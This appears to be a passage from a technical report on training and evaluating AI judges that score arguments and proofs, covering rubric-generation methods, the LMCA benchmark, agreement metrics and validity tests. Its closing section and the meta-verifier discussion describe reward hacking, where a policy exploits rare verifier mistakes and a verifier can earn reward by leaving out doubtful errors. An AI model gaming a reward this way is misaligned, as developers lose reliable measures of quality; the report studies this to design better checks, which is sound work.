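2. They showed a language model the prompt, the answers and the preference labels. The model wrote "hard rules", which are requirements stated in the prompt, and "principles", which are more general qualities that could explain the preference.
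3. The same model then compared the answers again using this rubric. With only one pair of answers, the researchers kept the rubric only if the model chose the preferred answer. With longer ranked lists, the rubric had to give the right result on at least half of the pairs, and they kept only those pairs.
4. They trained one model to write a rubric from the prompt alone, and another to choose between two answers with the rubric in view. Both started from Qwen3-8B.

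The trained pair agreed with the labels 70.1% of the time on average across a set of benchmarks. The same base model reached 57.7% when it wrote and applied rubrics without this training. The best comparable reward model of similar size reached 61.7%.

Xu and colleagues start with two models trained in this way and then improve them in repeated cycles. They first train the judge on a fixed rubric for each example, with one reward for picking the preferred answer and another for addressing every criterion in the proper format. They then keep the judge fixed and train the rubric writer, which gets a reward of 1 if its rubric leads the judge to the preferred answer and 0 if it doesn't. This alternating training raised the average from 70.1% to 74.8%. Training the rubric writer first gave an average of only 72.4%, probably because an untrained judge gives the writer a noisy signal.

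Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, focus on bad rubrics. They had two 8-billion-parameter models judge difficult answer pairs with and without rubrics that the models had written themselves. GPT-5 sorted the rubrics into good and bad ones:

| Rubric given to the judge | Tulu3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Good | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Bad | 39.6% | 49.3% |

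Judges did about as well with a random rubric as with none, and worse with a bad one. The comparison between good and bad rubrics is partly circular, because GPT-5 graded the rubrics on whether they separated the preferred answer from the rejected one. Still, the judges clearly used the rubrics, and misleading criteria could make them switch from the right answer to the wrong one.

The method in *C2* therefore trains the judge to reject rubrics. For each pair, the base model writes 16 rubrics, and the researchers compute how strongly the base model, acting as judge, favours the preferred answer:

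m = ln( P(preferred answer) / P(other answer) )

A rubric counts as helpful if m is above zero and higher than it was without a rubric. It counts as misleading if m is below zero and lower than it was without one. Suppose the judge gives the preferred answer a 60% chance without a rubric, so m = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41. A rubric that raises that chance to 80% is helpful, with m ≈ 1.39. One that lowers it to 30% is misleading, with m ≈ −0.85. One that lowers it to 55% is neither, because m falls but the judge still picks the preferred answer.

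Kawabata and Sugawara train the rubric writer to favor the most helpful rubric over the most misleading one. They train the judge to choose the preferred answer and to classify the rubric as helpful or misleading. If the trained judge classifies a rubric as misleading, it judges the answers again without the rubric. Average accuracy was 58.3% for Tulu3-8B and 78.5% for Qwen3-8B, compared with 55.0% and 74.7% for judges trained on the same labels without rubrics.

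For 4,903 of the 5,000 pairs they used with Tulu3-8B (98%), the model's 16 rubrics included at least one helpful and one misleading one, so it had written criteria favouring each answer. Tulu3-8B was a weak judge before training and may be unusually easy to sway, but this shows how much a judgement can depend on which criteria are kept.

### How disagreement comes back

In all three methods, the preference label decides which criteria survive. That causes trouble if the labels reflect something other than validity. Consider again Ana, Ben and Carla, who compared a dull but valid argument A with a lively but invalid argument B. Two of the three preferred B, so a dataset of majority labels would list B as the better argument. If a judge applied each of two possible criteria correctly, the methods would treat them like this:

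| Criterion | Argument it favours | *OpenRubrics* filter | Reward for the rubric writer in Xu and colleagues | Label in *C2* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The conclusion follows from the premises | A | Discarded | 0 | Misleading |
| The text is lively and easy to read | B | Kept | 1 | Helpful |

The *C2* labels are based on the assumption that each criterion also moves the judge further towards the argument it favours. All the methods would count the validity criterion as a failure on this pair, although it identifies the property a developer might want to reward.

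The effect over a whole dataset depends on the method. Suppose annotators prefer the more rigorous argument in 60% of such pairs and the more readable one in the other 40%, and nothing in the prompt shows which they will prefer. The *OpenRubrics* filter then keeps rubrics about rigour for the first group and rubrics about readability for the second. A model that learns to imitate them will write about rigour roughly 60% of the time and about readability the rest of the time, so its rubrics will reproduce the annotators' split.

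In Xu and colleagues' method, a rubric about rigour receives an average reward of 0.6 and one about readability receives 0.4, so reinforcement learning favours rubrics about rigour for every prompt. That is good here, but if the 60/40 split in the labels were reversed, the rubric writer would learn to leave rigour out. In both cases the rubric would look like an agreed standard, with no sign that 40% of the labels favoured the other quality.

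Liu and colleagues accept that their rubrics may carry over biases from the data and models they used, especially for subjective criteria. The methods might still work well for validity if experts first did the difficult work of comparing the arguments on validity alone, and their judgements were used as the labels. The model would then have to find criteria that explain those judgements, such as not treating one possible cause as the only one.

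### Human-written and generated rubrics

Since these methods all aim to reproduce preference labels, developers also need to know whether the generated criteria resemble the ones people would write. To test this, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compiled *RubricBench*, a set of 1,147 answer pairs with human-written rubrics. They kept pairs with complicated instructions, a rejected answer that looked better on the surface (for instance because it was at least 1.5 times as long), or reasoning that judge models had assessed badly.

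Two annotators independently wrote yes/no criteria for each instruction without seeing the answers, so they couldn't tailor the criteria to a particular winner. A senior reviewer then combined the two lists, keeping only criteria that both annotators agreed on. Most of the final rubrics have four to six items.

Ordinary reward models and judges mostly chose the preferred answer 40–47% of the time, which is worse than guessing, as might be expected when the selection favours pairs that are misleading on the surface. Systems that wrote and applied their own rubrics reached about 58%. Human-written rubrics worked much better, with Zhang and colleagues reporting a 27% accuracy gap between them and model-written ones. Giving the models more computation didn't close the gap.

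They attribute much of the gap to requirements that the instruction implies but doesn't state. For example, a walking tour for elderly people needs rest breaks, and an explanation of blockchain for someone's grandparents should avoid jargon. Models were good at checking stated requirements but often failed to write down the implied ones. This matters for arguments because someone who asks for a case for a wealth tax rarely adds that the conclusion must follow from the premises. A generated rubric might include criteria for three reasons and a confident tone but omit validity.

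The gap may look larger here than it would elsewhere because the pairs are unusually hard and because the reviewer removed criteria on which the annotators differed, leaving only the least controversial requirements in the human rubrics. In the training experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, human-written rubrics had only a small lead, which disappeared when the model had a reference answer to work from. A reference answer probably supplies many of the requirements a model would otherwise miss.

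Developers can also compare two rubrics. Suppose a human rubric has five items and a model's rubric has eight. The model's rubric covers three of the human items, and four of its own items match nothing in the human rubric. Its recall is 3/5 = 0.6, and its "hallucination rate", as Zhang and colleagues call it, is 4/8 = 0.5. An unmatched item isn't necessarily wrong, since a short list leaves out many reasonable criteria, as Sadler's collection of essay criteria shows. For validity, developers could just check whether any item in the model's rubric asks for a judgment of it.

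### Training a judge that returns one number

The next step is to train or prompt a verifier to apply the rubric. The simplest kind returns only a score. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (August 2026) describes how the LMCA researchers trained one from Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters.

Language models usually write out their reasoning before they rate a critique. Different attempts can give different ratings, so researchers average several, which is expensive. To train a model to reason better in this way, they would also want examples of good expert reasoning, while LMCA consists mostly of scores. The researchers therefore asked the model for a single digit from 0 to 9 and read off the probability it gave to each digit. The rating is the average digit, weighted by these probabilities:

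rating = 0 · p₀ + 1 · p₁ + … + 9 · p₉

The same critique and prompt always give the same rating, and the model needs to run only once.

Before training, skipping the reasoning reduced accuracy only slightly. The researchers measured error with a penalty for putting critiques of the same position in the wrong order, like the one in the LMCA rating test. Qwen's error rose from 0.100 with written reasoning to 0.108 with a single digit. Claude Opus 4.8's error rose more, from 0.050 with reasoning to 0.065 without, although the researchers had to approximate its single-digit rating because they couldn't read its probabilities.

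### One training target by hand

The researchers trained the judge to match a target probability for every digit, in the shape of a bell curve (a Gaussian) centred on the expert's score. If they had only trained its average digit to match that score, the model could have got the average right in a useless way, for example by splitting its probability between the lowest and highest digits. The bell curve also penalises a near miss much less than a large error, which makes sense when experts themselves are unsure whether a critique deserves 0.5 or 0.6.

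Suppose an expert gives a critique 0.6. For this example, assume that we multiply expert scores by 9 to fit the digits, which puts the centre at 5.4, and that the curve has a standard deviation of 1. The weight of digit d is then e^(−(d − 5.4)² / 2). Adding up the weights of all ten digits gives 2.507, and dividing each weight by this total gives the target probabilities:

| Digit | Distance from 5.4 | Weight | Target probability |
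|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 | 0.056 | 2.2% |
| 4 | 1.4 | 0.375 | 15.0% |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.923 | 36.8% |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.835 | 33.3% |
| 7 | 1.6 | 0.278 | 11.1% |
| 8 | 2.6 | 0.034 | 1.4% |

The other four digits share about 0.2%. Training lowers the cross-entropy between the target probabilities q and the model's probabilities p:

loss = −( q₀ ln p₀ + q₁ ln p₁ + … + q₉ ln p₉ )

A model that matches the target exactly has a loss of about 1.4, the lowest possible value here. Another model might put 39.6% on digit 0, 59.6% on digit 9 and 0.1% on each digit in between. Its average is also 5.4, but its loss is about 6.9, so training moves it away from this distribution.

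The bell curve pulls scores at the ends of the scale slightly towards the middle. If an expert gives a worthless critique a 0, the curve can only spread upwards, because there is no digit below 0. With a standard deviation of 1, a model that matched this target perfectly would have an average digit of 0.52, which corresponds to a score of about 0.06. This doesn't change the order of the critiques, but it matters if a developer wants a 0 from the judge to mean the same as a 0 from an expert.

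This kind of target also represents disagreement better than a single number. If two experts gave the same critique 0.2 and 0.8 and the judge trained on both scores, it would minimize its loss by predicting a distribution with two peaks. A developer could see the split in the probabilities. But the final rating averages the two peaks into 0.5, so a reward based only on that rating loses the disagreement.

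### What training achieved

The researchers trained Qwen with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common technique that trains a small set of additional parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. It suits a dataset of only a few hundred critiques. They split the data into training and test sets in five different ways so that a result wouldn't depend on one lucky split. For each split, training made three passes through the training data.

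The error on the test critiques fell in all five splits, closing about half of the gap between the untrained model and Claude Opus 4.8. Three passes turned out to be too few. On the fourth split, the researchers continued to twelve passes:

| Training on split 4 | Critiques used | Error on test critiques |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.1106 |
| Three passes | 343 | 0.0758 |
| Twelve passes | 262 | 0.0532 |

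The longer run cut the original error by about half, even though it used fewer critiques because the researchers had set some aside to monitor progress. This is an impressive improvement from so little data, although the twelve-pass result comes from only one split. The error measure depends only on how the judge orders critiques of the same position. Halving every score would leave the error unchanged, so these figures don't show that the judge's 0.9 means the same as an expert's. Tests on rewritten critiques and on weak ones give a better idea of what the judge learned.

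A judge that returns only a digit also gives developers no explanation to check, so they may see that a score is wrong but not why.

### Training a verifier to find flaws in proofs

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier that explains its score. They wanted to reward mathematical proofs, and noted that models trained only to reach correct final answers often call a proof valid when it has obvious logical flaws. Their verifier reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution, describes the flaws it finds and gives the proof one of three scores:

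- **1:** The proof is complete and rigorous, and justifies every step clearly.
- **0.5:** The overall logic is sound, but the proof has minor errors or leaves out details.
- **0:** The proof has a fatal error or a serious gap, or it doesn't address the problem.

A proof that relies on a result from a published paper can't get full marks unless it also proves that result. The middle level, like the one in the draft rubric for arguments, is for reasoning that an author could easily repair.

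To get training data, the researchers collected 17,503 problems from mathematics competitions and had a model write proofs. Mathematical experts scored a random sample of the proofs. During training, the verifier received

reward = F · ( 1 − |s′ − s| )

where s is the expert's score, s′ is the verifier's, and F is 1 if the verifier used the required format and 0 otherwise. If the expert gave 0, a verifier that gives 0 earns 1, one that gives 0.5 earns 0.5, and one that gives 1 earns nothing.

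This reward depends only on the score, which is a serious weakness. A verifier can earn the full reward by giving a bad proof a 0, even if the flaw it describes isn't there. Preference labels have the same problem, as when Ben and Carla chose the same argument for different reasons.

### Checking the verifier's criticisms

Shao and colleagues therefore trained another model, which they call a meta-verifier, to check the criticisms. Experts rated a set of the verifier's analyses. An analysis got 0 if all the flaws it reported were imaginary and 0.5 if only some were real. It got 1 if all of them were real and the score fitted them, with 0.5 for an analysis that was otherwise sound but misstated something or gave the wrong score for the flaws it found. The meta-verifier learned to predict these ratings, and its rating M became a further factor in the verifier's reward:

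reward = F · ( 1 − |s′ − s| ) · M

The meta-verifier's average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier scored proofs as accurately as before. Because the verifier was trained to get high ratings from the meta-verifier, new expert ratings would be better evidence that the analyses improved.

The meta-verifier also checks only the flaws that the verifier reports. Its instructions are to accept an analysis that finds no flaws, even if the proof has obvious ones. Take a proof that an expert scored 0.5 because of one minor error, and assume that the verifier uses the right format:

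| Verifier's analysis | Factor for the score | M | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 0.5 and reports the real error | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives 0.5 and reports the real error and an imaginary one | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gives 0.5 and reports only an imaginary error | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives 1 and reports no errors | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The verifier can get a higher reward by leaving out a doubtful error than by reporting one that turns out not to be real. This incentive disappears for proofs with fatal errors, where giving a score of 1 gets no reward. The formula therefore strongly discourages false reports of errors, but discourages missing minor errors less.

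Only the expert's score penalises an oversight, and experts are slow. Shao and colleagues later replaced them with an automatic procedure:

1. The verifier analyses each new proof many times.
2. The meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a flaw, also several times, and the majority decides whether the analysis is valid.
3. If enough valid analyses agree on the lowest score given, the proof gets that score as its label.
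4. If no analysis finds a genuine flaw, the proof gets a 1. The researchers discard any remaining proofs or send them to experts.

The procedure works because repeated attempts can find flaws that one attempt would miss. If each analysis has a 20% chance of finding a certain flaw, and the attempts are independent, at least one of sixteen will find it 97% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁶). But if the verifier never recognises that kind of flaw, more attempts won't help. The proof will then get a label of 1, and the next version of the verifier will learn from that label. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgements, but don't give a figure. They used only these labels in the last two rounds of training.

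A similar check might work for arguments, and LMCA already has much of the data for it. Experts have rated whether the flaw alleged in each LMCA critique is real and how much damage it does. A model trained on those ratings could check a validity verifier's objections, and might reject the objection that Aunt Dahlia's first premise contains a moral claim. But experts may disagree more about such objections than about errors in a proof, and the check would still miss any invalid inference that the verifier didn't mention.

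## How a verifier is checked against experts

The simplest way to check a verifier is to give it arguments that experts have already rated and compare the scores. A close match shows that the verifier can reproduce the experts' judgements on similar texts, but not that the experts were right or that the verifier followed the arguments. How close the match looks also depends on how researchers measure it.

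### Measures that favour different judges

Suppose experts gave four critiques of the same position overall scores of 1.0, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. Three judges then score the same critiques:

| Judge | Scores | Correlation | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error | Weighted ranking error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 0.95, 0.80, 0.75, 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Indifferent | 0.40, 0.40, 0.40, 0.40 | undefined | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
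| Careless | 1.00, 0.40, 0.20, 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The correlation is 1 when a judge's scores rise in a straight line with the experts' scores. The generous judge has a correlation of 1 even though it gives a worthless critique 0.70. LMCA's main score, as Epoch AI describes it, is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the average of the experts' overall ratings, multiplied by 100.

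Mean absolute error is the average gap between the judge's score and the experts'. Mean squared error squares each gap before averaging, so one gap of 0.9 counts as much as 81 gaps of 0.1.

The weighted pairwise ranking error uses the penalty from the LMCA rating test. For each pair of critiques of the same position, the penalty is the gap between the experts' scores if the judge puts the pair in the wrong order, and half the gap if the judge rates them equally. The careless judge put the worthless critique above those with expert scores of 0.4 and 0.2, so its penalties total 0.6, an average of 0.10 over the six pairs. For comparison, random ratings had an error of 0.173 on the 2025 edition of LMCA, and the best model at the time, GPT-5, had 0.080.

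The generous judge does best on correlation and ranking error, the careless judge on absolute error, and the indifferent judge on squared error. A developer should use the generous judge to pick the best of several critiques, but not to accept only critiques that score above 0.6, because it would accept all four.

### Why weak judges do well near the middle

It seems odd that the indifferent judge, which can't tell the critiques apart, has the lowest squared error. But the same thing happens whenever a judge is often wrong. Suppose that experts score every critique either 0 or 1, and that a judge picks the right side with probability a. If it gives q to critiques it thinks are good and 1 − q to the others, its expected squared error is

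a(1 − q)² + (1 − a)q²

A judge's expected squared error is lowest when the probability it assigns to its own verdict, q, equals its accuracy, a. A judge that is right 80% of the time can lower its error from 0.20 to 0.16 by answering 0.2 and 0.8 instead of 0 and 1. A judge that is right 60% of the time can lower its error from 0.40 to 0.24 by answering 0.4 and 0.6. That is only 0.01 lower than the error it would get by giving every critique 0.5.

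An unsure judge can reasonably give cautious scores, but squared error then mostly measures caution. Cooper and colleagues found that only a few of the leading models of 2025 had a lower squared error on LMCA than a judge that always gave the dataset's average score, a little over 0.3.

Absolute error doesn't reward hedging in the 0-or-1 example, but it also depends on how high or low a judge tends to score. If most critiques are weak, a judge that tends to give low scores will have a lower error than one that tends to give average scores, even if neither can tell strong critiques from weak ones. Ranking errors avoid this problem but use less of the data. In the 2025 edition, 163 of the 442 positions had only one rated critique, so ranking errors can't be computed for them.

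### The Aunt Dahlia mistake in numbers

To compare models with experts on the whole rubric, the LMCA researchers use the same weighted distance as for comparing raters. Claude Opus 4's rating of Critique 1, which objects that Aunt Dahlia's first premise "already contains an 'ought'", shows how it works. The expert scores here are those of Emery Cooper, the dataset's main rater:

| Item | Cooper | Opus 4 | Weight | Contribution to the loss |
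|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Centrality × strength | 1 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Correctness | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Clarity | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Dead weight | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Single issue | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0 |

The total loss is 0.73, about three times Opus 4's average of 0.242 on the dataset. The loss is similar against the other two experts' ratings, at 0.71 for Oesterheld and about 0.69 for Nguyen. A judge that gave 0.5 on every item would have had a loss of only 0.45.

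Opus 4's written reasoning shows what went wrong. It wrote that premise 1 describes a belief and is "grammatically descriptive", which is the main reason to reject the critique. But it also wrote that the premise "smuggles in normative content" because the belief is about what Bertie ought to do, and called this a well-known fallacy. Its reasoning doesn't address whether somebody could accept premise 1 without accepting any moral claim. The explanation is fluent and refers to a real philosophical problem, so a developer who skimmed it might well agree.

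Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thought. They could prevent some of these failures by putting worked examples in the prompt. The models' built-in thinking modes made little difference in 2025. With thinking switched on, Claude Opus 4's ranking error fell from 0.099 to 0.094, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112.

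### A judge that accepts too many objections

In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) found a similar tendency across many objections. They gave a language model a definition, such as "A game is an activity done for fun", and asked for a counterexample. Another copy of the model repaired the definition, and the process repeated. Drucker, Mahowald and three philosophy graduate students then judged 60 counterexamples that Claude Opus 4.5 had written for 20 concepts. Opus 4.5 also judged them.

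A counterexample was valid if the definition wrongly included or excluded the case described. All six judges accepted the case of a stressed professional poker player, who is playing a game but having no fun. They all rejected the case of a family whose nearest neighbour lives two miles away as a counterexample to a definition based on "close proximity", because two miles can be close in the countryside.

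On average, the people accepted 32% of the counterexamples and Opus 4.5 accepted 60%. Drucker and Mahowald's figures imply the following totals for the 300 human verdicts, five on each counterexample:

| | Person accepted | Person rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 accepted | 84 | 96 |
| Opus 4.5 rejected | 12 | 108 |

Human verdicts matched 90% of Opus 4.5's rejections of counterexamples but only 47% of its acceptances. A judge like this could be quite useful for throwing out bad objections, but its approval is little evidence that an objection is good.

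Nearly all of Opus 4.5's disagreements with the human raters went in the same direction, but neither kappa nor raw agreement shows this. Kappa ranged from 0.23 to 0.46 between Opus 4.5 and the individual raters, and from 0.10 to 0.38 between pairs of people. The averages are 0.33 for Opus 4.5 and 0.27 for the human pairs, so the model seems to agree with people better than they agree with one another. Raw agreement suggests the opposite, at 64% for Opus 4.5 and about 68% for the human pairs. People rejected most of the counterexamples, so kappa discounts their agreement with one another more heavily.

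The human verdicts aren't a perfect standard. The raters split over whether a mother who says "You left the milk out again" is accusing her child without saying that the child did something wrong, and one rater pointed out that the definition of "accuse" was ambiguous. The same model also wrote and judged the counterexamples, so it may have repeated its own mistakes, and a different judge might be less lenient. Still, some of Opus 4.5's reasons were poor. Four of the five people denied that children's make-believe without rules is a game. Opus 4.5 judged that it is, partly because developmental psychologists and game theorists supposedly say so. The LMCA rubric gives no credit for such appeals to authority.

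Drucker and Mahowald used Opus 4.5 to judge thousands more counterexamples, and they treat the share it accepted as an upper limit on what people would accept. Researchers who use a verifier to count sound objections could do the same, after measuring how lenient it is on a sample that people have judged.

### The agreement ceiling

Even a verifier that judged every critique perfectly wouldn't match the experts' scores exactly, because experts make mistakes and sometimes choose between 0.4 and 0.6 for no clear reason. The agreement ceiling is the expected score of such a verifier. Cooper and colleagues estimate it at roughly 85 out of 100 for LMCA, based on how closely experts agreed on the arguments that at least two of them had rated.

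A textbook calculation shows how agreement between raters implies a ceiling. Assume that each rating is the critique's true quality plus random noise, and that the noise is independent and equally large for all raters. If two raters' scores have a correlation of ρ, a perfect judge's correlation with the average of n raters is

√( nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) )

With one rater, the ceiling is √ρ, where ρ is the correlation between two raters, so a ceiling of 0.85 would correspond to a ρ of about 0.72. If four such raters had scored every argument, the ceiling would be about 0.96. The ceiling therefore depends on how many raters scored each argument as well as on how hard the arguments are.

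A verifier's measured agreement with an expert also depends on whether the expert has rechecked their ratings. When Emery Cooper rechecked hers, they moved closer to the group's final average. If that average is near the truth, a perfect verifier would match her rechecked ratings better than her first ones.

The calculation is unreliable if the raters share a mistake. Their agreement on it raises the estimated ceiling, and a verifier that makes the same mistake gets a higher score. A verifier could even score above the ceiling by learning a rater's personal habits along with the quality of the arguments, so an LMCA score of 90 would be a reason for suspicion.

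*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical procedure for testing whether a verifier could replace a human rater, using a modest number of human-labelled examples. Across ten datasets, models could sometimes replace people. The LMCA rating test allows a rough comparison between 2025 models and experts. GPT-5's average distance from the experts' final average was 0.169, compared with 0.081 to 0.127 for the experts' initial ratings. The comparison favours the experts somewhat, since their own later scores were part of that average.

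### LMCA scores and the wider index

In August 2026, Cooper and colleagues reported that the best models' LMCA scores were still well below 85. Extrapolating from the trend up to then, they roughly estimated that scores would start to level off near the ceiling about a year later. They update a public leaderboard of scores as companies release new models.

Their best-known figure, 73.6 for Claude Opus 5 (with a 95% interval of ±2.1), isn't an LMCA score. It is a score on the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which combines three benchmarks:

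- LMCA counts for 60%.
- ACCoRD, which tests whether a model's stated probabilities and preferences are logically consistent, counts for 20%.
- DTBench, a set of 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory, counts for the other 20%.

The index has a higher ceiling than LMCA, about 91 instead of 85, because a perfect model could score 100 on the other two parts (0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 100 = 91). An index score of 73.6 could come from an LMCA score of 70 and an average of 79 on the other parts, or from 65 and 86.5. DTBench probably raises the index, since Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of its questions correctly. Random guessing gets 40%, according to Epoch AI.

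### One person's ratings

Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of LMCA's 1,461 arguments. The dataset contains 2,140 ratings, so at most 679 arguments have more than one rating, and at least 782, more than half, have only one. For those arguments, the experts' "average" is a single person's rating, nearly always Cooper's.

The critique about people without legs, from the earlier discussion of clashing intuitions, shows why the number of raters matters. Cooper gave it 0.35 overall, while the other three raters gave it 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. A verifier that also gave it 0.35 would be well below the four raters' average of 0.63, but it would seem exactly right if only Cooper had rated the critique.

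A verifier could therefore come close to the ceiling by learning to predict Cooper, including any tendency to be harsh on appeals to intuition. Her ratings may be excellent, but a high score can't show that. Researchers could get a better idea by reporting scores separately for arguments with several raters.

### Tests for surface cues

A verifier may also match the experts for the wrong reason. In LMCA, model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, while long critiques written by the researchers are almost always strong. Cooper and colleagues therefore suspect that a model could do well by recognising who wrote a text. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* tests for this with the fine-tuned Qwen that rates a critique with a single digit.

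On one of the five test sets, the results for critiques that an expert had scored 0.1 or lower were:

| Author of the weak critique | Number | Average score before training | Scored 0.9 or more before training | Scored 0.9 or more after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Person | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

Before training, Qwen rated bad critiques too highly, especially model-written ones. Fluent or confident writing may have raised its ratings even when the reasoning was poor. But the LMCA researchers had also used judge models to select critiques for the dataset, so the weak ones may be unusually likely to be overrated by such models.

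The drop to 0% is encouraging, but Qwen might just have learned to mark down anything that reads like a language model wrote it. Researchers could check this by testing whether Qwen also gives low scores to good model-written critiques after training.

The improvement reported in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* persisted when critiques were paraphrased, so the model had not simply memorised phrases. But a paraphrase keeps many other cues, perhaps including the critique's length, topic and number of points. Even the untrained model gave a critique and its paraphrase almost the same score. A judge can score paraphrases consistently and still be wrong, because it may overrate a bad argument in every wording.

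Translation into Mandarin changes the text more thoroughly. After three passes through the training data, the trained model did worse on the translations in two of the five test sets. The researchers suspected that they had stopped training too early. Their longer run on split 4, described earlier, also included translations:

| Training on split 4 | Ranking error in English | Ranking error in Mandarin |
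|---|---|---|
| None | 0.111 | 0.098 |
| Three passes | 0.076 | 0.084 |
| Twelve passes | 0.053 | 0.055 |

After twelve passes on split 4, the judge was almost as accurate in Mandarin as in English, so English phrasing is unlikely to explain much of its improvement there. But its Mandarin ratings on this split had already improved after three passes, so the longer run doesn't show whether more training would have helped on the two other splits, where training had made the Mandarin ratings worse.

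### Planted errors

Researchers can also build validity tests whose answers don't depend on anyone's ratings, for example by taking a valid argument and breaking it. "Every ballot that arrived late went uncounted. Ruth's ballot arrived late. So Ruth's ballot went uncounted" is valid. If we swap the second premise and the conclusion, we get "Ruth's ballot went uncounted. So Ruth's ballot arrived late", which is invalid because her ballot might have gone uncounted for another reason.

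The verifier should be run separately on the original argument and the altered, invalid version, and should pass only if it accepts the original and rejects the altered one. If a verifier rejected 90% of invalid arguments but also 30% of valid ones, then in a collection of 1,000 arguments, 100 of them invalid, it would reject 90 invalid arguments and 270 valid ones, so only a quarter of its rejections would be correct.

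The person planting the error must check that it makes the argument invalid. Deleting a premise, for example, leaves the argument valid if the conclusion follows from the remaining premises. The edit may also leave awkward wording that the verifier could learn to detect instead of the error, so the test should include edits that keep the argument valid, such as reordering the premises. A good result would still show only that the verifier can detect the kinds of error somebody thought to plant.

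### Formally checked proofs

In a formal language such as Lean, a program checks whether every step of a proof follows from the rules and the stated assumptions. Researchers could write the same proof in ordinary prose, ask the verifier whether it is valid, and compare its verdict with the program's. They could then remove a necessary step from both versions, confirm that the program rejects the formal one, and test the verifier on the prose one.

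The program checks the formal version, so somebody still has to make sure that it means the same as the prose. For example, if Aunt Dahlia's argument is written in a formal language that treats truth as a property of sentences, its premises establish only that the sentence "Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline" is true. To conclude that he ought to marry her, the author has to add a rule that lets us infer what a sentence asserts from the fact that it is true. The program will accept the argument with this rule and reject it without it, but it can't determine whether the rule was part of the original argument, or whether the second premise is a moral claim.

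Formal checking is therefore most useful for mathematics and for short arguments whose meaning is clear. It would be much harder to use on a typical LMCA critique, which may depend on an analogy or an intuition.

### Equivalent restatements

Researchers can also test a verifier on arguments whose validity nobody has established, by replacing a sentence with a logically equivalent one. For example, "If the bridge is safe, the inspector signed the form" is equivalent to "If the inspector didn't sign the form, the bridge isn't safe," so swapping them can't change whether an argument is valid. If a verifier gives different verdicts on the two versions, one verdict must be wrong. A verifier that does this on 20% of such pairs is therefore wrong on at least 10% of those arguments.

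Similar tests exist for arguments that aren't equivalent. Adding a premise can never make a valid argument invalid, and neither can replacing the conclusion with something weaker that follows from it. A verifier that gives probabilities should therefore never assign an argument a lower probability of being valid after either change. These rules don't apply to argument strength, because new information can weaken the support for a conclusion that isn't certain.

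ACCoRD applies the same idea to a model's beliefs. For example, a model shouldn't give "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. Cooper and colleagues had models generate nearly 14,000 such constraints of 18 types, then checked and approved the 567 that count towards the index. Similar constraints on validity verdicts would be easy to produce, but a verifier could satisfy all of them by calling every argument valid. Researchers would also need to test verifiers on arguments with planted errors, which would immediately expose one that does this.

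## What happens when a model is trained against the verifier

A verifier can pass all of these checks and still be a poor reward, because the checks use arguments chosen before the verifier scored them. During training, the policy keeps writing new arguments, and those that score well become more common, including any that score well by mistake.

### How rare mistakes become common

Suppose half of the starting model's arguments are valid, and the verifier scores each of them 0.8. Another 49% are invalid and score 0.2. The last 1% are also invalid, but some feature of them makes the verifier score them 1. On a random sample this verifier would look excellent, because it is badly wrong about only one argument in a hundred.

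Under the training objective given earlier, with a penalty of size λ, the best policy makes each argument's probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(reward/λ):

| Penalty λ | Average reward | Valid arguments | Misleading arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.51 | 50% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.60 | 64% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 0.78 | 91% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 87% | 13% |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 48% | 52% |
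| 0.03 | 0.99 | 6% | 94% |

As the penalty shrinks, the average reward keeps rising, but the share of valid arguments rises at first and then collapses. Researchers call it over-optimisation or reward hacking when the reward rises while the policy moves away from what the reward was meant to measure. Training for longer can have a similar effect to lowering the penalty, because it also takes the policy further from the starting model.

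A test set can easily miss a weakness this rare. After fine-tuning, the LMCA judge gave none of 58 weak model-written critiques a score of 0.9 or more, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. Even at a rate of 1%, a batch of sixteen weak critiques would have a 15% chance of containing at least one overrated critique, which training would then reinforce.

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured over-optimisation in preference-based reward models, using a separate "gold" reward model to stand in for true quality. As they optimised against the ordinary reward model, the gold score rose and then fell.

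Some mistakes matter much more than others. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, assume that the true quality of the starting model's answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the rewards are too. If q(u) is the true quality of an answer with reward u, the average quality after training is

∫₀¹ q(u) · e^(u/λ) du / ∫₀¹ e^(u/λ) du

The exponential gives the highest rewards far more weight than the rest. With λ = 0.1, a perfect reward model raises average quality from 0.50 to 0.90. A reward model that ranks the worse half of the answers in reverse order does almost exactly as well, but one that ranks the better half in reverse order reaches only 0.60.

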